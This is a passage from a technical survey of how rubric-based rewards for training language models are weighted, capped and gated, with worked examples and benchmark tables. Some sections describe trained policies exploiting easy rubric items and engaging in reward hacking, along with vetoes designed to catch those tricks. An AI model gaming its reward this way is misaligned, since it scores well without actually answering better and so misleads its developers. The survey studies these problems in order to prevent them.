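$$\mathbf{A}=\begin{pmatrix}1&2&2\\ 1/2&1&2\\ 1/2&1/2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The weights are the matrix's principal eigenvector, the set of positive numbers that keep their proportions when the matrix multiplies them:

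$$\mathbf{A}\begin{pmatrix}0.493\\0.311\\0.196\end{pmatrix}\approx 3.054\begin{pmatrix}0.493\\0.311\\0.196\end{pmatrix}$$

The hospital item gets about 49% of the score, the danger signs 31% and the explanation 20%. The multiplier, 3.054, measures consistency. It would be exactly 3 if every ratio in the matrix matched the ratio of the final weights. Here the first item counts twice as much as the second and the second twice as much as the third, so the first should count four times as much as the third, but the matrix gives it only twice as much. If the model had instead rated the third item twice as important as the first, the multiplier would be 3.5 and the weights would all be equal. When inconsistency passes a threshold, Yang and colleagues show the model its earlier judgments and have it compare the pairs again.

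The choice of *α* can change which answer scores higher. An answer that only says the brother should go to hospital scores 0.493 here, narrowly below one that meets the other two items but never mentions hospital. With *α* = 3, the hospital item gets 58% of the weight and the first answer scores higher.

Yang and colleagues tested the weights on the six benchmarks of paired answers described earlier, keeping the items and verdicts the same. These are the shares of pairs in which the better answer scored higher:

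| Benchmark | Equal weights | Weights a model assigns directly | Importance labels | Pairwise weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 0.771 | 0.778 | 0.782 | 0.795 |
| ResearchQA | 0.583 | 0.589 | 0.604 | 0.612 |
| JudgeBench | 0.762 | 0.770 | 0.763 | 0.783 |
| RM-Bench (chat) | 0.740 | 0.731 | 0.760 | 0.769 |
| RewardBench (hard chat) | 0.805 | 0.802 | 0.816 | 0.818 |
| RewardBench 2 (precise instructions) | 0.720 | 0.723 | 0.746 | 0.762 |

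Compared with equal weights, direct weights raised accuracy by an average of 0.2 percentage points, labels in the style of Gunjal and colleagues by 1.5, and pairwise weights by 2.6. These simple labels therefore achieved more than half of the improvement from pairwise weights. The strongest rival method, which gives correlated items less weight, did about as well as the labels or slightly better on most of the benchmarks.

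The judge mattered much more than the weights. On JudgeBench, scoring with equal weights picked the better answer in 58.9% of pairs when GPT-4.1-mini checked the items and in 80.2% when Gemini-3.5-Flash did. Pairwise weighting also takes many queries. A 30-item rubric needs 870 for one round of comparisons, although the weights can be reused for every answer to that prompt. Yang and colleagues caution that a general model may not know enough about a field such as healthcare to rank the rubric items.

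They also trained three models on real users' prompts, using the same rubrics with different weights. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge prefers a model's answer to a reference answer, and its length-controlled version adjusts for any advantage due to length. The table gives length-controlled win rates, with the ordinary ones in brackets.

| Model | Untrained | Equal weights | Pairwise weights |
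|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.7 (17.3) | 19.1 (21.6) | 23.5 (26.2) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.1 (27.8) | 33.8 (40.3) | 37.7 (42.8) |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.1 (51.9) | 43.7 (54.4) | 46.4 (57.0) |

Training Qwen2.5-7B with equal weights raised its ordinary win rate by 12.5 points but its length-controlled win rate by only 3.8, which suggests that much of the apparent gain came from length. By contrast, the advantage of pairwise over equal weights grew from 2.6 to 3.8 points after the length adjustment for this model and barely changed for the other two. GPT-4.1 both chose the weights and judged the final answers, so some of the gain may reflect that model's biases.

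### Verdicts as evidence of one quality

All of these methods add up points. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, instead treat the verdicts as evidence about a single underlying quality, in the way that some examinations estimate a candidate's ability from the questions answered correctly. Each item has a difficulty $b_i$ and a discrimination $a_i$, which describes how sharply the item separates good answers from poor ones. An answer of quality *z* meets the item with probability

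$$P_i=\Phi\big(a_i(z-b_i)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. At $z=b_i$ the probability is one half. The method assumes that quality is normally distributed around zero with variance $\sigma^2$ and takes as its reward the value of *z* that best explains all the verdicts, which is the one that maximises

$$e^{-z^2/2\sigma^2}\prod_i P_i^{\,s_i}(1-P_i)^{1-s_i}$$

A small network predicts each item's difficulty and discrimination from the text of the prompt and the item, and keeps learning from new verdicts during training.

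Suppose an average answer meets three items with probabilities of 84%, 50% and 16%. One answer meets the two easier items and another meets the two harder ones, so a sum gives both 2 out of 3. With every discrimination and the variance set to 1, the first answer gets an estimated quality of 0.34 and the second 0.25, because the second failed an item that most answers meet.

Yazdani and colleagues' reward led Qwen3.5-4B to meet 1.7 percentage points more rubric items than ordinary summing did, averaged over four sets of rubrics. With two other models, the differences were −0.2 and +0.1 points. For every combination of model and rubric set, the median answer was also shorter than after training on sums, with average reductions of 11% to 48% depending on the model. It is encouraging that a model can meet about as many items in fewer words. However, each figure comes from a single training run,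 and the scores all measure how many items the answers met, so we can't tell from them whether the answers showed better judgement.

The method assumes that a better answer is more likely to meet every item. That is doubtful when items conflict, as in the earlier case where answers that cover more tend to be less well organised. The model cannot represent an item that better answers fail more often. It will tend to equate the underlying quality with coverage, which most of the items share, and to treat the quality items as uninformative. The imbalance in the list would then affect how quality is defined. Yazdani and colleagues suggest estimating several qualities for rubrics with such trade-offs.

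A second assumption is that verdicts are independent once quality is known, but in tests, verdicts on similarly worded items still overlapped. In simulations of judge errors, the method did better than a plain count when the errors affected particular items, but slightly worse when the judge was lenient towards long answers.

### Where weights run out

Someone has to choose the budgets, and Poeltl and colleagues say that their experts set the constants by judgment. Leaving the choice to the judge may not help much. *RUBAS* (2026), a study of safety training for AI agents, found that one fixed set of weights did as well on safety as weights the judge wrote for each task, or slightly better. Shan and Shao warn that the way scores are combined can conceal whose values dominate. A single budget for all prompts is also unlikely to suit both a literature survey and a medical emergency.

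Categories can also bring back the problem that budgets were meant to solve. Suppose the writer of the head-injury rubric sorts the content items into three categories (emergency advice, medicines and alcohol, and background and recovery), then gives each of these and quality a quarter of the score. The short answer gets full marks for emergency advice and quality and nothing for the rest, so it scores 0.50. The exhaustive answer scores 0.75. The totals are the reverse of those under the half-and-half budget, because content now has three categories and quality has one. Equal averaging across categories, as in Huang and colleagues' method, can cause this problem. Even in MBABench-2.0, formatting and structure together carry more weight than accuracy.

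The experiments on value trees suggest that a writer who sets the budgets before listing any items may avoid part of the bias towards whatever is spelled out in detail.

Putting a large budget on few items also makes scores more sensitive to the judge's errors. Under the half-and-half budget, each quality item is worth 0.25, the same as the short answer's lead, so one wrong verdict on a quality item produces a tie. An error on a content item shifts a score by only 0.06. GPT-OSS-120B disagreed with the frontier models' majority on 8% of items. If a judge errs at that rate and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in the four quality verdicts is 28%.

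*RAR^2* (2026) deals with such noise by having the judge check the same answer several times. If $q$ is the probability that the judge passes a given answer on an item, the variance of a single verdict splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(s)=\operatorname{Var}(q)+\mathbb{E}[q(1-q)]$$

The variance in an item's averaged verdicts comes partly from stable differences between answers and partly from the judge's inconsistency. On HealthBench, unstable items made up more than 40% of the training signal. The method drops an item for the current group of answers unless there is strong enough evidence that stable differences account for at least half of this variance. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 49.7 on HealthBench, compared with 46.2 when trained on the averaged verdicts without dropping any items.

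Filtering out items that judges score inconsistently removes a whole category if its only item is dropped. Judges may score items about priorities or tone least consistently, so the filter could remove those and leave the factual ones. *RAR^2* does let developers protect chosen items. It also found that making the judge deterministic improved its consistency but lowered its agreement with experts by more than 15%, so consistent verdicts are not necessarily correct.

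Even with well-chosen weights and an accurate judge, an answer can earn much of a summed score from easy items. In MBABench-2.0, an agent that returns the input file unchanged scores about 50%, although the experts had already discounted nine items that the file largely satisfies. The heaviest item, correct final calculations, is worth at most 10.4% of the score, so a workbook with wrong results can still score almost 90%. Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 90.1 at its highest reasoning setting, but no agent passed more than 16% of the tasks under a separate rule that requires correct results and tolerates few other failures.

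Pairwise weights have the same limit. If a 30-item rubric has one essential item and 29 equally important others, *α* = 3 gives the essential item 3/32 of the score, or 9%, and any four of the others together outweigh it. Under the labels of Gunjal and colleagues, four Optional items outweigh an Essential one. This may partly explain why tripling the weight of critical items did not improve appropriateness in the medical control run.

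Ryu and colleagues instruct the judge to weight absence-based items so that violating one loses at least as many points as the answer could gain by meeting more of the items it guards. Under this rule, a correctness item that guarded ten average items in RubricHub's ankle-surgery rubric would need about 76 points, whereas the largest listed weight is ten.

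## Splitting, merging and down-weighting overlapping items

Setting weights and budgets leaves the list of items unchanged. A developer can also change it by splitting broad items or merging similar ones, or keep every item and give less weight to those that repeat each other. The right choice depends on how the items are related.

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, print a 30-item rubric for a sales email, in which the sender offers online shops a service that makes their websites faster. It contains duplicates, overlapping items and items that are merely correlated:

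| Relation | Meaning | Example from the email rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | Both items ask for the same thing in different words | "Speed improves SEO rankings" and "speed improves search engine rankings" |
| Overlapping | One passage can meet both items, but an email can also meet either one alone | Cites a well-known company or study; gives a case study from the industry |
| Correlated | The items ask for different things, but the same emails tend to meet both | Uses an analogy; names techniques such as caching |

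If two items state the same requirement, an answer that meets it gets the points twice. Correlated items reward different things, but they gain influence on the score because they vary together. For example, a long email is more likely to have room for both an analogy and a list of techniques.

### The case for finer items

An item that every answer meets can't help to rank them, but a finer item might. In a law question about malicious prosecution, most answers will consider the legal elements of the claim, while some may name only two of the four. Shen and colleagues turn this idea into a procedure:

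1. GPT-4o reads the prompt and eight sample answers, four of its own and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and writes a first list of items.
2. Whenever more than two of the eight answers meet an item, GPT-4o proposes two more specific ones.
3. One filter discards a new item if it favours the answers of a weaker model, Llama 3 8B, over those of GPT-4o. Another discards it if an existing item contradicts it or covers at least 70% of its meaning.
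4. The process repeats until the filters have rejected 15 proposals.

The average list grows from 7.4 items to about 20. Shen and colleagues tested the lists on 350 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is correct and the other contains a subtle error. They also used PPE, with 10,200 pairs that people had compared. With GPT-4o as judge, these are the percentages of pairs in which it picked the better answer:

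| Rubric | JudgeBench | PPE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9 | 55.2 |
| Written from the prompt and sample answers | 66.8 | 64.7 |
| Split and filtered, equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 |
| Split and filtered, weights chosen by a language model | 72.4 | 72.6 |
| Split and filtered, weights adjusted for correlation | 73.3 | 73.7 |

Of the 17.7 points gained on JudgeBench, 11.2 came from writing a rubric while looking at sample answers, 3.2 from splitting and filtering, and 3.3 from the adjusted weights. On PPE, splitting and filtering added 6.5 points and the adjusted weights added 2.5. The PPE figures are more reliable, since 3.3 points on JudgeBench corresponds to only about 12 pairs.

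When all eight sample answers came from GPT-4o, the split rubric with equal weights reached only 57.4% on JudgeBench, barely more than with no rubric. So much of the benefit seems to come from what Gemini's answers contained.

Shen and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for longer lists. Suppose *m* items are equally informative and equally noisy, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another. The probability of choosing the worse answer is then at most

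$$\exp\left(-\frac{\mu^2}{2\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}\right)$$

where $\mu$ measures how strongly an item favours the better answer and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of its errors. The second fraction is the number of independent items that the list is worth. With no correlation, going from 7 items to 20 nearly triples it. With a correlation of 0.3, it rises only from 2.5 to 3.0, and it can never exceed 3.3. Finer items therefore help mainly when they test something new.

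The bound also assumes that every item favours the better answer, and the sales email shows how splitting can break that assumption. The user wanted the email to be as short as possible. The first list had seven items, including a 100-word limit and a ban on jargon and technical details. The final list of 30 still has one item on brevity, but it drops the item against technical details and adds one that rewards naming techniques such as caching. Others reward an analogy, a case study, statistics and an outline of the process, so no email could meet every item and stay short.

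The filter that compares strong and weak models could make this worse. If the stronger model writes longer answers, an item that rewards brevity will favour the weaker model, and the filter will discard that item. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can fail where people prefer brevity or caution, and recommend turning it off or replacing it in such cases.

This problem can't show up on JudgeBench because the responses in each pair differ in correctness. It could show up on PPE, but accuracy rose there, so rubrics like the one for the email can't account for most of the results in ordinary chat. The training results again lean towards coverage. Qwen3-4B, trained on rubrics with the adjusted weights, gained 12.5 points for completeness on HealthBench Hard and 5.5 for accuracy.

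### How whitened weights work

The adjusted weights in the table are known as whitened uniform weights. Whitening converts a set of measurements into new ones that are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The weights follow in four steps:

1. Estimate the covariance matrix of the verdicts, $\Sigma$, from a set of answers. Nobody has to say which answers are better.
2. Multiply the verdicts by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, which produces uncorrelated scores with a variance of 1.
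3. Add up these new scores with equal weights, because without labels there is no reason to prefer one of them.
4. Rewrite the result as a weighted sum of the original verdicts.

With $\mathbf{1}$ as a column of ones, the weights are

$$\mathbf{w}\propto\Sigma^{-1/2}\,\mathbf{1}$$

Shen and colleagues prove that these weights offer the best guarantee when nobody knows which of the new scores separate good answers from bad ones, as long as none of those scores is higher for the worse answer.

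If the items are uncorrelated, the formula divides each item by its standard deviation. An item that 10% of answers meet gets 1.7 times the weight of an item that half of them meet. The judge's errors on the rarer item also count for more, as in Huang and colleagues' method.

Now suppose *k* items have the same variance *v*, a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, and no correlation with the rest of the rubric. Each row of their covariance matrix adds up to $v[1+(k-1)\rho]$, so multiplying the matrix by a column of ones just rescales the column by that number. The matrix $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ rescales it by the inverse square root. Each item's weight and the joint weight of all *k* are therefore

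$$w_i=\frac{1}{\sqrt{v\,[1+(k-1)\rho]}},\qquad k\,w_i=\frac{k}{\sqrt{v\,[1+(k-1)\rho]}}\;\longrightarrow\;\sqrt{\frac{k}{v}}\quad\text{as }\rho\to 1$$

An unrelated item with the same variance has a weight of $1/\sqrt{v}$. So *k* nearly identical items together count $\sqrt{k}$ times as much as one. Four copies of a requirement count double, compared with four times in a plain sum and once if the writer keeps a single copy. (The matrix has no ordinary inverse when items are exact duplicates, so the result is a limit.)

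Whitening thus removes the extra influence from correlation but not the influence from the number of items. In the constructed case, a correlation of 0.3 within each group cut the quality items' covariance share from 20% to 9.5%, and whitened weights restore it to 20%. If the writer then splits each content item into two that always get the same score, the quality items' share is 2.6% in a plain sum and 11% with whitened weights, which is their share of the longer list (2 of 18 items).

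### The head-injury answers again

Suppose the eight content items in the head-injury rubric are four pairs of duplicates, in table order. The short answer meets two pairs and both quality items, and the exhaustive answer meets all four pairs and neither quality item. If all items have the same variance and the pairs are otherwise unrelated, whitening gives each content item $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, of the weight of a quality item. The short answer then scores $4/\sqrt{2} + 2 \approx 4.83$ and the exhaustive answer scores $8/\sqrt{2} \approx 5.66$, so the exhaustive answer still wins. Merging each pair instead produces a tie, as before.

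The table shows the scores as shares of the points available and includes two cases where the content items are correlated instead of duplicated.

| Treatment of the items | Short answer | Exhaustive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Whitened, four duplicate pairs | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Whitened, correlation of 0.3 within content and within quality | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| The same, with −0.2 between content and quality | 0.66 | 0.68 |
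| Duplicate pairs merged | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Whitening narrows the gap in every case but never closes it or reverses the order, because it accounts for uncertainty about how informative each item is. If a developer knew that all the items were equally informative, the weights under the same theory would be proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}$, without the square root. With those weights, *k* duplicates count as one item and the two answers tie.

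A stronger correction isn't always better, because a covariance matrix doesn't show whether items repeat each other or cover separate facts that tend to appear together. The warnings about painkillers and alcohol are both useful, but whitening discounts them if thorough answers usually include both. That would be wrong for a literature survey, where breadth is the goal.

The matrix also mixes two kinds of correlation. Shen and colleagues' bound concerns correlated errors, but verdicts on unlabelled answers also correlate because better answers meet more items. Discounting the second kind of correlation removes some of the evidence that an answer is good.

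The matrix is also hard to estimate. Twenty items have 190 pairwise correlations. If the eight sample answers were the only data, the estimated matrix would have a rank of at most seven, so computing the weights would need some further correction.

Whitened weights still reduced the loss of accuracy from further splitting. When Shen and colleagues let splitting continue until 20 proposals had been rejected instead of 15, accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 70.0% to 66.3% with equal weights but only from 73.3% to 73.1% with whitened ones.

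### Other ways to discount repetition

*Rubric Dropout* removes a random part of the rubric at each training step, without changing the item weights, so that the policy can't rely on any one item. All answers in a group are scored on the same remaining items. For the largest model, removing about half of the items raised the stronger judge's late-training score from 28.2 to 30.1 on HealthBench Hard and from 50.4 to 57.4 on ResearchQA.

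Removing an item has little effect if a near-copy stays. When three items repeat one requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear in only 12.5% of steps. Block dropout groups items with similar wording and removes each group as a unit, so the requirement disappears in half of the steps. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than removing items independently, across three model sizes and two fields. Almost all of these comparisons use single runs. The 2.8-point gain comes from one pair of runs in the only setting with two runs of each method. In the other pair, independent removal scored 1.1 points higher.

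Block dropout also doesn't correct a lopsided list. On average, it shrinks every item's contribution by about the same factor, so the items' relative weights stay the same. One rubric in the paper has 16 items for a question about the typical age range for nursemaid's elbow, a common injury in small children. The items form five blocks, one of which contains two items that require a brief, focused answer. If all items carry equal weight, that block has 12.5% of the points with or without dropout. Weighting the blocks equally would give it 20%. The grouping is also imperfect, because two items that require the same peak age, 2 to 3 years, are in different blocks.

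A different group, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MatrixReward*, builds a discount for correlation into the weights. A judge compares every pair of answers in a group on each item, which gives each answer a win rate per item. If $d_i$ is the spread of the win rates on item *i* and $\rho_{ij}$ is the correlation between items *i* and *j*, the weight is

$$w_i\propto d_i\sum_{j\neq i}(1-\rho_{ij})$$

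Suppose a rubric has two duplicates and one unrelated item, all with the same spread. Each duplicate gets a quarter of the weight and the unrelated item gets half, so the duplicated requirement counts once. This discount shrinks as the list grows. In a rubric with 28 unrelated items, the pair of duplicates counts 1.93 times as much as one unrelated item. For the head-injury answers with four duplicate pairs, the formula gives 0.61 and 0.78, close to the results of a plain sum.

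The rubrics in *MatrixReward* have only three to five items, which suits the formula. The method combines the formula's weights with preset ones and rewards answers for being close to the best win rates in the group and far from the worst. A model trained this way averaged 63.0 on four benchmarks, compared with 60.2 for preset weights alone and 61.5 for a variant whose weights ignored correlation. But a version that adjusted the distances for covariance, which is closer to full whitening, scored only 61.1. According to the paper, this is because whitening discounts the directions in which answers are good in several ways at once. The same model judged the training answers and the benchmarks, so these differences may partly reflect that judge's preferences.

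Developers can also train the rubric writer to produce shorter lists. In *Rubric-Arrow* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the writer produces six rubrics for a prompt, and a judge uses each to score two answers that people have already compared. A rubric earns 1 if it ranks the pair correctly and −1 if it doesn't. The shortest correct rubric earns 1.1 if the correct ones average at least five items. When all six rubrics rank the pair correctly, this 0.1 bonus is the only difference between their rewards, and GRPO scales it up to an advantage of about 2.2 for a single shortest rubric and −0.4 for each of the others.

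The trained evaluator averaged 73.1% over ten tests with the bonus and 72.3% without it, although it scored lower with the bonus on three of the ten. The bonus depends on the number of items, not on how much they overlap, so a writer can earn it by deleting a duplicate, but also by dropping an item on tone or joining two separate facts in one sentence.

### The case against merging

In *Many Voices, One Reward*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) delete overlapping items only when their wording is identical. A language model writes five separate lists for each prompt, in the roles of a user, a domain expert, an educator, an AI researcher and a linguist. The researchers argue that when several roles ask for much the same thing, their agreement may show that it matters, and merging the items would reduce its weight.

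They tested this by having a language model merge the lists. Accuracy fell with every judge they tried. With Qwen2.5-7B, it dropped from 59.2% to 52.7% on RewardBench 2 and from 56.9% to 43.7% on JudgeBench. But they also told the model to delete both items whenever two contradicted each other, and to keep no more than 20 items. Five lists of three to seven items can contain up to 35, so the model may have removed many that weren't duplicates. The experiment shows that this kind of clean-up is risky, but it doesn't isolate the effect of merging.

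The agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because one model writes for all five roles and may repeat the same patterns. The smallest judge scored 45.1% on JudgeBench with five lists written in a single role and 55.1% with lists from the five roles. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from the variety of items rather than from repetition.

If Fu and colleagues are right that repetition is evidence of importance, a developer can still merge duplicate items and raise the remaining item's weight for each role that asked for it. This keeps the evidence without giving a requirement extra weight because one writer phrased it three ways. Adding up the duplicates' weights instead would leave the scores unchanged, apart from errors by the judge.

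A stronger objection is that merging distinct requirements, unlike deleting a duplicate, creates compound items, which ask for several things at once. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, 36.0% of the items that judges wrongly credited were compounds that the answer met only in part. This shows a common way for judges to be too generous, but it isn't an error rate for compounds, because it depends on how many of the items were compounds.

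Merging also magnifies the judge's errors, as happens whenever a few items carry many points. Even with an accurate judge, merging loses information, because an answer that covers three of the four parts gets the same zero as one that covers none.

Merging items can also make a rubric look better without changing what it requires. Aich and colleagues' failure score retention, where lower is better, falls when a writer merges equally weighted items.

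Developers therefore face a trade-off between fair counting and reliable judging. Splitting a subject into small items gives the judge simple questions, but each item adds weight to that subject. Combining them into one large item avoids the added weight, but the judge then has to check several things and reduce them to one verdict. If two items are true duplicates, the writer can just delete one. If they are distinct requirements, the developer can have the judge check them separately and then combine the verdicts, either by dividing a fixed number of points among the items or by giving credit only when all of them are met.

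## Caps, gates and grouped items

In a summed score, an answer can make up for missing an important item by meeting easier ones, which researchers call compensation. Changing the weights changes how many easy items this takes but rarely prevents it. Developers have tried three stronger kinds of rule. A cap limits the total credit an answer can earn from a class of items. A gate withholds credit unless the answer meets a condition. Grouping gives credit for a set of items only when the answer meets all of them.

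### Why a sum invites compensation

Let $p_i$ be the probability that the policy's answer meets item *i*. If all weights are positive, the expected score and the gain from raising one probability are

$$\mathbb{E}[S]=\frac{\sum_i w_i p_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[S]}{\partial p_i}=\frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The gain from meeting an item depends only on its share of the points, not on how hard it is or what else the answer gets right. In an example from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care earns as many points as a reminder to stay hydrated. The decision takes clinical reasoning that the policy doesn't reliably have, while the reminder takes one sentence, so easy items are the best target. This is the paper's argument about what the reward encourages, and it doesn't prove where training will end up.

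Summing item scores may not give essential items the weight that rubric writers intend. Gunjal and colleagues told the models writing their rubrics that omitting an Essential item invalidates the response, but a response that omits one loses only that item's points in the sum.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases, showing the incentive that existed before any training. Deleting the key advice lowered the summed reward by only 0.9 points out of 100, while naming a rubric item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3. If the two effects add up, replacing the key advice with one such mention would gain 6.4 points. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test changed the reward by only 0.3 points because no rubric item forbade it.

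The 0.9-point change is within the noise, because rewording an answer moved the reward by about as much. In a rubric of 30 equal items, losing one item lowers the score by 3.3 points, so in most cases the deletion probably changed no verdict. The advice may have appeared elsewhere in the answer, or the answer may not have met the relevant item even before the deletion. The test therefore shows that the reward barely changes when key advice is deleted, but compensation may not be the only reason.

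### Capping the credit for content

Suppose the eight content items in the head-injury rubric can earn at most four points in total. Both answers reach the limit, and the short answer gets two more points for quality, so it wins 6 to 4 instead of losing 8 to 6. It would also win with a cap of five points, but would tie with a cap of six.

The cap still limits the content score if the writer splits the content items, but an answer can reach it by covering fewer requirements. With 16 one-point items, covering just two of the original eight requirements earns the full four points. The cap also applies regardless of which items earned the points, so an answer that explains concussion, painkillers, alcohol and sport but never mentions a hospital gets the same four points for content as the short answer.

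Saturation is a gentler version of a cap, in which each further item is worth less. If the first four content items an answer meets earn a point each and any others earn a quarter of a point, the short answer wins 6 to 5, but a fuller answer still earns a little for its extra facts. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, use saturation so that gains on one dimension add less and less to the score beyond a threshold. They give no formula and don't test saturation separately. Their trained model's average over seven open-ended benchmarks rose from 65.3 to 70.5, but they also filtered the data, trained in two stages and combined scores in several other ways.

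Fan and colleagues cap how far any single item can separate two answers. Their judge gives each item a continuous score, the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No", so one very confident verdict can outweigh several ordinary ones. Their method, Dual-Center Clipping, has three steps:

1. Pool the scores of all answers in the group on all items, and split them into a low and a high cluster. The best split is the one with the smallest total distance between the scores and their cluster's median.
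2. Use the two medians as limits, and move any score outside them to the nearer limit.
3. Average each answer's scores.

In this constructed case, answer A meets two items and answer B meets one:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Raw total | Total after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 4 | 5 | −3 | 6 | 6 |
| Answer B | −4 | −3 | 14 | 7 | −1 |

Clipping scores to the medians, −3 and 5, reduces the 14 to 5 and raises the −4 to −3, which puts A ahead. Mistral-7B scored 43.3 on WritingBench before training. After training, it averaged 45.8 with raw scores and 52.2 with clipped ones, over three runs each.

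Dual-Center Clipping doesn't cap a class of items, though. If every verdict is correct and equally confident, the method reduces to counting the items met, which is how Fan and colleagues define the right ranking. The exhaustive head-injury answer would still win 8 to 6. The method makes the count more reliable, which helps only when the count is a fair measure.

### Withholding credit until a condition holds

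The strictest gate is a veto, which cancels the whole score. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues apply one when an answer fails a critical dimension, such as a check for reward hacking. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to describe images faithfully, does the same when the judge confirms a listed pitfall. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, write the veto as a product. If *V* is the set of veto items and *R* the ordinary score, the reward is

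$$R_{\text{veto}}=R\prod_{i\in V}s_i$$

One failed veto item makes the product zero, and no number of other items can restore the score.

*CARE* adds its veto items during training. At each step, a judge compares the policy's highest-scoring answer with a reference answer written by a stronger model. If the policy's answer seems to have exploited an item, the judge rewrites that item or adds a veto item against the trick. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues looked for unusually high rewards in their early runs and used the recurring tricks they found to write a rubric for later stages. They report that this prevented reward spikes and allowed longer training. Both approaches address tricks that nobody had seen when the original rubric was written, but only after the policy has used them.

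A veto for omitting the hospital advice doesn't affect the scores in the head-injury example, because both answers include it. A veto for not putting the urgent advice first cuts the exhaustive answer's score to zero. That seems too harsh, since the answer does say the brother should go to hospital, yet it would score no better than one that said he should sleep it off. A milder gate could withhold just the credit for the four background items when the urgent advice doesn't come first. The exhaustive answer would then keep its four points for emergency advice and lose by 6 to 4.

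Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, put a gate between required and optional points. If an answer covers $r_c$ of $r_t$ required points and $o_c$ of $o_t$ optional ones, its coverage score is

$$C=\begin{cases}0.8\,\dfrac{r_c}{r_t} & \text{if } r_c<r_t\\[2mm] 0.8+0.2\,\dfrac{o_c}{o_t} & \text{if } r_c=r_t\end{cases}$$

If the emergency advice is required and the background optional, the exhaustive head-injury answer still scores higher, 1.0 to 0.8, because the score covers only content. If the two quality items are also required, the short answer gets 0.80. The exhaustive answer meets four of the six required items, so it gets 0.53, with no credit for its background.

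Wang and colleagues also tested an all-or-nothing reward for truth. They call an answer grounded if none of its sentences is unsupported or contradicted, so one bad sentence loses all the credit. They trained Qwen3-4B on this reward alone, on the coverage score alone, and on a soft mixture that weighted grounding at 0.5, coverage at 0.4 and a judge's preference at 0.1.

| Training reward | Fully grounded answers | Coverage score | Factual sentences per answer | Win rate in creative writing |
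|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 | 20.8% |
| Grounding only | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 | 10.8% |
| Coverage only | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 | 37.6% |
| Soft mixture | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 | 29.2% |

The model trained on coverage alone wrote more than twice as many factual sentences, but fewer than a tenth of its answers were free of unsupported sentences. The model trained on grounding alone learned to write less. With a second model, answers shrank so quickly that Wang and colleagues added a penalty for very short ones. Only the soft mixture, a weighted sum, improved on the untrained model in every column of the results table. Wang and colleagues also report that multiplying coverage by grounding, which is a true gate, hurt performance outside the training tasks much as grounding alone did, but the table has no row for it.

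A gate can also work item by item. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, have a language model draw a graph of which items depend on which. Credit for using evidence, for example, depends on the facts being right, and a penalty for leaving out a medical caveat applies only if the answer gives medical advice. Let $v_i$ be the judge's score for item *i*, between 0 and 1. The adjusted score is

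$$\hat v_i=v_i\prod_{j}\big(\hat v_j+(1-\hat v_j)\,\lambda_{ij}\big)$$

where the product runs over the items that *i* depends on. If item *j* is fully met, its factor is 1 and nothing changes. If it is unmet, item *i* keeps only the fraction $\lambda_{ij}$ of its credit. Lv and colleagues set this fraction to 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 for a condition that decides whether the item applies at all. When the judge is undecided about a strong prerequisite and scores it 0.5, the dependent item keeps 0.6 of its credit.

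Suppose putting the urgent advice first is a prerequisite for each background item in the head-injury rubric. If the prerequisite is strong, the exhaustive answer gets 4 + 4 × 0.2 = 4.8 points and loses to the short answer, which gets 6. If it is weak, the exhaustive answer gets 6.4 points and wins.

Lv and colleagues compared their soft gates with hard ones, using the same graphs. These are average scores on three benchmarks that grade health conversations, writing and legal reasoning, over three training runs:

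| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gates | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Soft gates | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Hard gates did worse than no gates. Lv and colleagues suggest that hard gates discard valid credit when the judge makes mistakes. When people had judged the prerequisite met, hard gates preserved only 23% of the dependent credit, compared with 65% for soft gates. The graph's structure also matters, since randomly rewired graphs scored slightly below a plain sum on the health benchmark. Soft gates raised the two models' average from 66.5 to 73.3, but about half of that improvement came from wording, since writing the condition into each dependent item and then using a plain sum raised the average to 70.2.

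All three benchmarks grade answers against lists of criteria, so these gains could partly reflect fuller coverage. But people also preferred the answers from soft gating in 73% of blind comparisons, excluding ties. They were judging how well answers fitted the rubric and were not experts checking the facts.

### Paying for groups of items

In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the grouped reward goes by the name ProRubric. A language model sorts each rubric's items into two to five groups. Let $I_k$ be the items in group *k*. Let $q_i$ be 1 if the answer complies with item *i*, by meeting a positive item or avoiding a listed fault, and 0 otherwise. The reward is

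$$R=\frac{\sum_k W_k\prod_{i\in I_k}q_i}{\sum_k W_k},\qquad W_k=\sum_{i\in I_k}|w_i|$$

If the items are independent and $p_i$ is now the probability of complying with item *i*, the gain from raising it is
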